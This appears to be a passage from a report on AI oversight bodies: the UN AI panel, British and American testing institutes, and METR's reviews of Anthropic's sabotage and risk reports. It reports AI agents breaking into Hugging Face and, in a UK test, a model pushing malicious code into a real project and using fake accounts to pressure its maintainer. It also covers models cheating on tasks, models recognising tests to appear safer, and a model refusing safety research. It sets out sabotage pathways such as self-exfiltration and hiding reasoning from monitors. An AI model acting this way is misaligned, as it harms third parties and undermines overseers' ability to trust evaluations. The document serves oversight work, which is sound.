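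Tucker and colleagues also ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get more prominence than everyday harms and inequality, and point out that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The report only partly supports this criticism. Loss of control appears in several chapters, but far more of the text deals with jobs, languages, children's rights, disinformation and poor countries' access to AI. The critics are right, though, that the panel never explains how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers can attribute any emphasis they dislike to whoever sits on the panel.

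### Declaring interests

The report lists the donors but not how much each gave, whether it gave money or services, or on what conditions. It also contains no declarations of members' own interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence of undue influence, but they object that the public has to take the panel's independence on trust.

They compare the practice of three other scientific bodies:

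- The IPCC's experts disclose their interests confidentially, and a standing committee reviews what they disclose.
- The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, puts each expert's form in a searchable public database.

Resolution 79/325 requires candidates for the UN panel to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and requires members to keep doing so after appointment. It does not specify who checks the disclosures, whether the public may see them or what happens when a conflict is found. Members also promise, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise does not cover a salary or a shareholding, which can affect someone's judgement without any instructions.

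A confidential system can work if people trust the committee that runs it, and the privacy may make good candidates more willing to serve. The case for publication is stronger for AI than for many other subjects, because industry pays for so much of the research that many qualified experts will have some connection to it. Banning all such connections would exclude too many experts. A public register would at least let readers see the connections and judge for themselves.

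The dispute reached the press in September, when the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it had assessed. According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such a conflict could be anything from an old research grant to a current salary, and a tie to a company's funder is less direct than a stake in the company. An acknowledged conflict also does not show that anybody changed a finding. But the July report gave readers no information with which to check such an allegation, a weakness Tucker and colleagues had identified two months earlier.

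They had also proposed that the UN publish declarations and set up a standing committee on conflicts, with rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. Donors would pay into a common fund, so that no government's money supported a particular piece of work. The secretariat would be kept separate from the panel's scientific work, because the office that coordinates it has its own policies to promote. Member states and the UN would have to make the changes to funding and staff, but the panel could publish its methods at any time. The two next steps that the panel listed in July, producing more thematic briefs and taking account of the Geneva discussions, would not meet these demands. The next obvious occasion to meet them will be the panel's first full report, due in 2027.

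### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

The first thematic brief tested how the panel would handle a recent, contested event. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel published its assessment on 21 September and summarised it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it. He believed all three had now occurred in a real system.

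The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that people would stay in control.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, replied that the system had done exactly what its makers built it to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces its rules. They wanted the panel to say more about the company's responsibility and to put more weight on legal liability. They also thought the panel read too much into the text that agents produce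 while working. The panel had explained that words such as "cheat" were only shorthand for observable behaviour, but elsewhere it described agents as having "willingly" taken a risk for the benefit of their group.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint about the July report. The panel's definition of AI mentions neither objectives nor designers, whereas an influential 2019 definition mentions objectives that people set. Salvaggio conceded that the report identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

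The two explanations of the break-in are compatible. Weak security explains how the agents got in, and the way OpenAI trained and instructed them helps explain why they tried. Liability would give a company a reason to fix both, but its engineers would still need to know what went wrong in training. The critics' warning about language is sensible, since a reader may take "willingly" literally, but the concern about misalignment does not depend on machines having human motives.

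### What wide membership buys

Pouget and colleagues expected wide membership to win an assessment more support from governments but to slow it down. Wide membership might also make the text less precise, because more viewpoints bring more possible objections to each sentence, and vaguer wording is an easy way to satisfy objectors.

The UN panel has worked quickly. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes about three, whereas the UN panel wrote its first report after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its work shows some signs of haste. The report's summary claims that over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but a later chapter puts the figure at roughly 60 percent since 1940, and only for the United States. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports,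 and the panel released its brief on Hugging Face as an "advance unedited version".

The panel's text lost more sharpness in some places than in others. Its section on the future sorts possible developments into short, medium and long term without giving a year for any of them, so nobody will be able to check it the way they could check a forecast. But the panel was blunt about developers who do their own testing. Members may have found this easy to agree on, because companies in two countries make almost all the leading general-purpose models, and only four of the 40 members come from those countries.

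Having members from many countries has also improved the panel's science. They pointed to evidence that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a model that passes its safety tests in English may still be unsafe in other languages. In Tigrinya, which millions of people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A panel from a few rich countries could easily have overlooked such problems.

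The panel's legitimacy is real but incomplete, because only one of the two countries with leading AI developers voted for it. China voted in favour and asked the panel to make helping countries build their own AI capacity a core issue. The United States voted against it, and also declined to endorse the second edition of Bengio's other report. Neither the panel's worldwide membership nor the other report's narrower group of experts has won over the government with the most power over frontier AI. The panel most clearly benefits the many countries that cannot assess AI themselves and would otherwise have to rely on the companies or on a foreign government.

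Some critics doubt that such a broad mandate can be scientific. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) points out that the panel worries about a few companies' power while encouraging poorer countries to adopt AI, which often means buying from those companies. He argues that how a country should attract investment or build computing capacity is a political question, however neutral the experts try to be. This objection applies less to the findings on evaluations and safeguards, which are mostly matters of fact.

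Governments could have had a larger role without controlling the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an advisory council that could review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Currently, a government that disagrees with a finding can say so when the co-chairs brief the General Assembly, up to twice a year, but its objection does not appear beside the finding.

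In November 2026 Guterres called for an international framework for managing AI risks, with comparable assessments and credible, independent oversight, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports. The panel cannot provide that oversight because it has no right to inspect developers' models or records and depends on others to do the testing.

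## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Government testing institutes, unlike the UN panel, run their own experiments on frontier models, sometimes before release. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The British institute now has far more money and publishes more than the American one. The American government has used more power over developers and has explained little about how it decides.

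### The British institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government recruited technical experts into a task force on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. In a UK Parliament transcript, the chair of a House of Lords hearing complains about the body's "continual name changes". A new government changed the name again in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes that British officials had earlier defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. The renamed institute left out bias and freedom of speech and concentrated on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but it continued to study whether models act as their developers intend.

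The British institute is part of a government department. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that more than 100 technical specialists work there. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, compared with about $10 million for the American centre, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The staff publish some results on particular models, along with technical papers and a general review called the Frontier AI Trends Report.

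The British institute had tested over 30 models, some before release and some after, all in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP (Narayan, 2025). Access was patchy at first. In 2024 a committee of MPs was worried by reports that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly. Wired-Gov reported that the committee wanted the next government to name any company that withheld access.

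In January 2025 the Labour government promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to give the institute a basis in law. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the legal basis was meant to strengthen voluntary collaboration, so ministers were not proposing to compel access. Nearly two years later, Britain still has no law on frontier AI safety.

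### One test, from access to report

In late 2025 Anthropic gave the institute a pre-release version of its model Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute's researchers tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it as an in-house programming assistant.

The testers could not watch the model at work inside Anthropic, so they built a simulation by adapting Petri, a free auditing tool that Anthropic had released. They gave the model files, tools and assignments like those of a real programming assistant, and used a second AI system to simulate the users and the computer. They varied how much freedom the model had and what motive it might have for sabotage, such as the prospect of being replaced, then searched the records for cases where it had sabotaged the work. They also checked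 whether models could tell the simulation from real use.

The researchers tested four models and found no confirmed sabotage by any of them. The pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, but the person asking can see a refusal, whereas sabotage might go unnoticed. When asked to, the model could distinguish tests from real use.

The AI Security Institute regarded the result as encouraging initial evidence. It warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success, and that it needed to test more scenarios. Readers know about these serious limits because the institute published its method along with its result.

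Anthropic alone decided when to release the model. If the researchers had found sabotage, they could have told Anthropic, ministers and eventually the public, but they could not have delayed the release. In April, Narayan (2026), in another answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, described the institute's job as gathering evidence on the risks to inform government decisions and suggesting improvements to developers.

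### The test that went wrong

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that some of the AI agents in the test had taken action against real people and organisations.

The test asked each model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block help with hacking, to measure the most a model could do. It had also deliberately given the models access to the internet. According to ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026), the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of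 them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. A maintainer noticed the code and rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm and told the public about the incident a week after discovering it.

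On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations into why the model had done this. In the institute's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated targets and found that the model's written reasoning often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were not real. The researchers then edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to the Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it frequently answered that attacking would harm a real person.

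The targets in the replays really were simulated, but honest confusion should have led the model to make bad arguments both that targets were simulated and that they were real. The institute found only the first kind. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

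XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that the two investigations reached different conclusions about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at recognising tests. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models mentioned being tested more often. If they behaved better because they recognised the tests, they may be no safer in real use.

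### Who evaluates the evaluator?

Both investigators had a reputation to protect. The institute had connected models to the internet with their safeguards off and, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports, had not told them to stay off it. Its mistakes in the instructions for some runs also made the task harder and pushed the model towards more extreme methods. An inquiry into the model's alignment directs attention to what Anthropic got wrong. Anthropic pointed out that the internet access was deliberate and said that its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, though the public cannot check the second claim.

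The institute responded well once it learned of its accident. It disclosed what had happened quickly and in detail, and accepted that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves. It has since improved its security and monitoring, and no longer gives models internet access by default in cyber tests. Sealed environments are less realistic, however, and a model may more easily recognise that it is being tested.

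Where the institute and Anthropic agree, their different interests make the finding more believable. But they also need each other, because the institute wants early access to Anthropic's next model and Anthropic benefits from being able to say that a government has tested it. No outside body with powers of its own investigated the institute's choices. AI testing has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation crashes and can criticise the regulator as well as the airline because it is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration.

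Private evaluators make such mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. An outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet.

### "Not a regulator"

In October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has eleven MPs from three parties, began an inquiry into AI safety. It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished with the institute and senior officials, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each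 company used its own safety thresholds and judged for itself whether it had met them.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, subtitled "AI safety and security", came out on 18 November 2026. It calls the institute's work "invaluable" but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about an incident. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees.

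The committee concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, with a new regulator separate from the institute. Ministers would set the limits, the institute would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out the main proposals:

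- **Access:** developers of systems that the government designates as high-risk would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access.
- **Verification:** those developers would have to back up their safety claims, and the regulator could require an independent check. A significant change to a system's abilities, safeguards or use would lead to a new assessment.
- **Power to stop:** the regulator could pause dangerous training or testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control.

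The committee also wants developers to report incidents and near misses, and protection for whistleblowers.

The American committee that distinguished risk assessment from risk management in 1983 advised against putting them in separate organisations, partly because regulators would then wait longer for answers. The MPs' plan risks the same delay, which may matter more for AI because it changes faster than chemicals do. But developers may be more candid with researchers who cannot ban their products. A separate regulator could also investigate the institute's accidents, if Parliament gave it that job.

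The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, the first being the lack of definitions of unacceptable harm. It asks ministers to supply these definitions, without which a regulator could not sensibly forbid a release.

### The government's answer

Governments normally have two months to reply formally to a committee, but ministers soon made their views fairly clear. In September Narayan (2026) had told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By December the government seemed unlikely to choose compulsory testing.

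Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports a 6 December interview with the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. The day before, the head of the intelligence service MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had suggested that developers must allow independent testing. When asked whether the law should force them to, Reynolds said that Britain might then lose access to frontier models, nearly all of which come from the United States and China, and that having "no one to regulate" is as bad as having no regulation.

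This is a real difficulty, and the committee acknowledged that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. But Reynolds was also conceding the committee's main point. If Britain cannot insist on a test for fear of losing access, the institute sees models only while developers find it convenient. Britain has some bargaining power, since it could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers. Whether companies would comply or leave depends on how much the market is worth to them and how burdensome the tests are. A law could start with modest duties, such as reporting incidents, which would give developers little reason to leave.

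The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, prefers an international agreement. On 30 November he told Parliament's Liaison Committee that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He asked the institute to publish its letter to him on the subject, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He also offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, but they may decline it.

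Britain's AI Security Institute has great influence over what the government believes but very little over what developers do. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

### The American centre

The American body began as the AI Safety Institute, which President Biden's administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In late 2024 it and the British institute published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 President Trump's administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as a turn away from "safety". The related consortium has about 280 members, including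 companies and universities. The government has not shared records of its meetings or achievements.

By October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

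The centre has a new name but does much the same work. Its scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. They look for what the centre calls "demonstrable risks", such as a model's ability to help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The centre has also published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

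Its leadership has been unstable. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned three months later, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering, took over temporarily. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. That month Trump also put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

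Closer contact with the White House may help the centre's findings reach decision-makers, but it also makes it harder for the centre's scientists to publish findings the president would dislike. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### Two models off the market

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which are legal limits on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. Customers regained access to the models on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions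 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing system in practice.

The British committee wants a regulator that can do roughly what the Commerce Department did. It also thinks companies, the public and Parliament should know who decides how much risk is acceptable, what the decision is based on, how to contest it and who enforces it. The public knows who acted in the American case, but not what standard the models failed. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

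Some secrecy is justified, because published details can help attackers, and a developer who knows the exact test questions can train a model to pass. Officials may also need to act quickly on a danger that no rule covers. They can still publish which models the framework covers, which kinds of danger count, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal. The British institute has published its methods, and even the details of its own accident, without explaining how to carry out an attack.

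Secrecy also makes a safety decision hard to distinguish from a political one. Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, links the June restrictions to a dispute involving the Pentagon over Anthropic's models. This does not prove that the government was punishing the company, and the models may have been dangerous, but officials who publish neither their criteria nor their findings cannot easily rebut the suspicion. The same discretion could protect a favoured company, and outsiders cannot tell whether a model the government allows passed a demanding test or was barely tested. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would create new reviewers with duties set out in law.

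The US government's discretion also affects Britain. Because export controls apply to foreigners, it might be able to stop the British institute from testing an American model even if the developer was willing. In that case, a British law compelling developers to give access would make it impossible for them to obey both governments, and the institute still would not get the model.

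## Outside reviews of a developer's own risk reports

The British and American institutes run their own tests. Since 2025, Anthropic and METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have tried a different approach, in which the developer argues in writing that the risk from its models is low and an outsider checks the argument. Anthropic now publishes these arguments regularly as risk reports. METR began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023.

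A written case gives a reviewer specific claims to dispute. In its early reviews, METR rated each main claim on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. METR could therefore accept a claim while rejecting Anthropic's reasons for it.

### How the argument works

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the sabotage risk from the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the LessWrong post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, this was the first time a developer had produced something like a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

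By "sabotage" Anthropic meant misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its staff considered nine ways this might happen. For example, a model might plant hidden weaknesses in code, tamper with the training data of its successors, copy itself to computers outside the company or distort decisions inside a major government. They gave three general reasons for thinking the risk very low:

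- **Capability:** Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of unsupervised work.
- **Concealment:** it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when told to.
- **Goals:** it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

They also described safeguards, such as software that monitors what the model does.

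The conclusion holds only if the risk is low on every pathway, so one pathway that Anthropic overlooked or misjudged could make it wrong. On any single pathway, the premises act as layers of protection that partly depend on one another. A model that is incapable of sabotage does no harm even if it has bad goals. But the evidence about a model's goals comes largely from tests, which the model may recognise, and monitoring works less well if the model can leave a bad plan out of its written reasoning. If the premise about concealment fails, the evidence about goals and the safeguards are both weaker, and the argument has to rely on the model's lack of ability.

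If the tests and the monitoring each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model, and their failures are independent, both will miss it 1 time in 100. If the same skill at concealment defeats both, the chance that both miss it is close to 1 in 10.

### The pilot review

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of the report with a small METR team in August 2025. The company also shared a critique by one of its internal teams, samples of data from its behavioural tests, and written and spoken answers to questions.

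METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own judgement would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing down thoughts about deception or other misbehaviour. This matters because monitors search a model's written reasoning for bad plans, and a model penalised for writing them down may learn to leave them out of its reasoning without abandoning them.

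Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate and admit the mistake, as well as on METR's question.

METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had done only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. Those estimates mattered for judging how much Opus 4's abilities might have jumped.

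The redactions were fairly small and mostly concerned training methods and research. METR compared the public version with the original, which ordinary readers cannot do. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut and thought the cuts were reasonable. But the comparison could not reveal anything that Anthropic had left out of both versions.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that a model might engage in "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down. A model may easily notice that a situation looks like a test and behave accordingly, even if it might struggle to hide a long, complicated plot. METR considered this unlikely to make Opus 4 dangerous, because of the model's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and the number of issues METR called significant fell from six to three.

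### Claude Opus 4.6

The next review took about a month, from February to March 2026. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report and an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions, none of which had much influence on its conclusions. Anthropic could veto the review, but only asked METR to reword one minor point that revealed too much about changes in training. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never been published.

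METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections. One was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's artificial tests. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from them, but METR was "uncertain" about this. The other was that a model that misbehaved in ways Anthropic's assessment had missed might also have worse faults that nobody had found. METR had caught the model cheating in 19 runs of its tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it had not checked the two in the same way.

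METR's other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could *not* do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three originally said this was likely and two said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, leaving none who thought so. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, and thought that a small staff survey would not reliably catch new abilities in any case.

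Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. In one test, the model had become much better at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true result was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

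Anthropic revised the report in March, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones, but both major objections remained, at least in part. METR also recommended that Anthropic's monitoring of its coding assistant cover nearly all of the model's work instead of 10 percent.

METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is relevant evidence, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model. It is also weak evidence about a model that only the developer's staff use.

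### An argument that failed

In February 2026 Anthropic also issued the first of its regular risk reports, which cover several dangers at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, under its revised safety policy, the company publishes one every three to six months and will "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review. METR reviewed the section on automated research, which covers the danger that AI might take over scientific and technical work and make progress too fast for people to control. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

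METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which came out in May, found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied heavily on another staff survey. METR criticised the survey's size, wording and limited choice of answers, and noted that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The largest gap was in the argument, which left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

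METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic again planned revisions, and METR covered them in an updated review but advised people to read the original.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) was published on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. It raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) links the change to recent incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The report also covered a more capable, unreleased model that Anthropic's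 staff used heavily.

By then the misalignment argument had eight main claims. One was that Anthropic had considered enough of the ways things might go wrong, and the rest of the argument depends on this assumption. One of the listed limitations is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic also disclosed some embarrassing failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights one episode in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. These disclosures make the report more believable, but as Mowshowitz observes, readers have to assume that Anthropic did not leave out anything worse. A review of documents can also miss failures like the one with the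 filters, because an outsider can judge from a description whether a filter would be effective but usually can't tell whether it is switched on.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's judgement on 20 October. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could again veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

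Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because safeguards or alignment training would have kept more capable models under control. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

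This last point is a change from the earlier reviews, in which METR found that the redactions made little difference to its conclusions. The public August report gave readers too favourable an impression of one safeguard. METR could warn them, but they could not see the examples to judge how serious the weakness was.

### A threshold that may already have been crossed

METR reviewed the August section on automated research separately, with far more access, including time on site. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold that would be reached when AI progress was twice as fast as before AI began to speed it up. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this threshold, though with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models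 was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

A companion report estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. One estimate, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought most of the current speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. These figures appear in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement").

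METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The terms allowed METR to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. One sceptic of runaway acceleration complained that the public version was "missing too much".

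Anthropic still judged that the threshold had not been crossed when it introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 days later. Mowshowitz objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The public benchmark estimate of 1.9 cannot show whether the threshold was crossed, because it is just under a doubling and its confidence interval extends well above and below 2. The answer also depends on how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Some of the redacted evidence might have helped outsiders decide who was right. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure, and that it published richer data than Anthropic had allowed METR to release.

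### Letting the outsider write the report

In each of these reviews, Anthropic set out the argument and METR responded to it. METR reversed these roles in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' intermediate reasoning and examine private evidence about how each company controlled its AI agents. METR then assessed whether agents working inside the companies could cause serious harm, might try to, and would have the opportunity.

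Each company received a private report on its own models and practices. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR might publish, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that AI agents could already do some tasks that would take people weeks, and that some agents had knowingly gone beyond what their users intended.

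In this procedure, unlike in a review of a developer's report, the outsider chooses the questions, so a company cannot avoid an awkward subject by leaving it out. The outsider can also put the same questions to several companies and learn what is common practice. But the companies still decided whether to take part and what private evidence the public could see. Each company's full results stayed private, so readers could not compare the four in detail.

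### Whose judgement must readers trust?

Readers of these reviews have to trust the developer to give the reviewer complete and accurate information, and also trust the reviewer's interpretation of it. Cotra (2026) addresses both problems in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity, six weeks before the November report came out.

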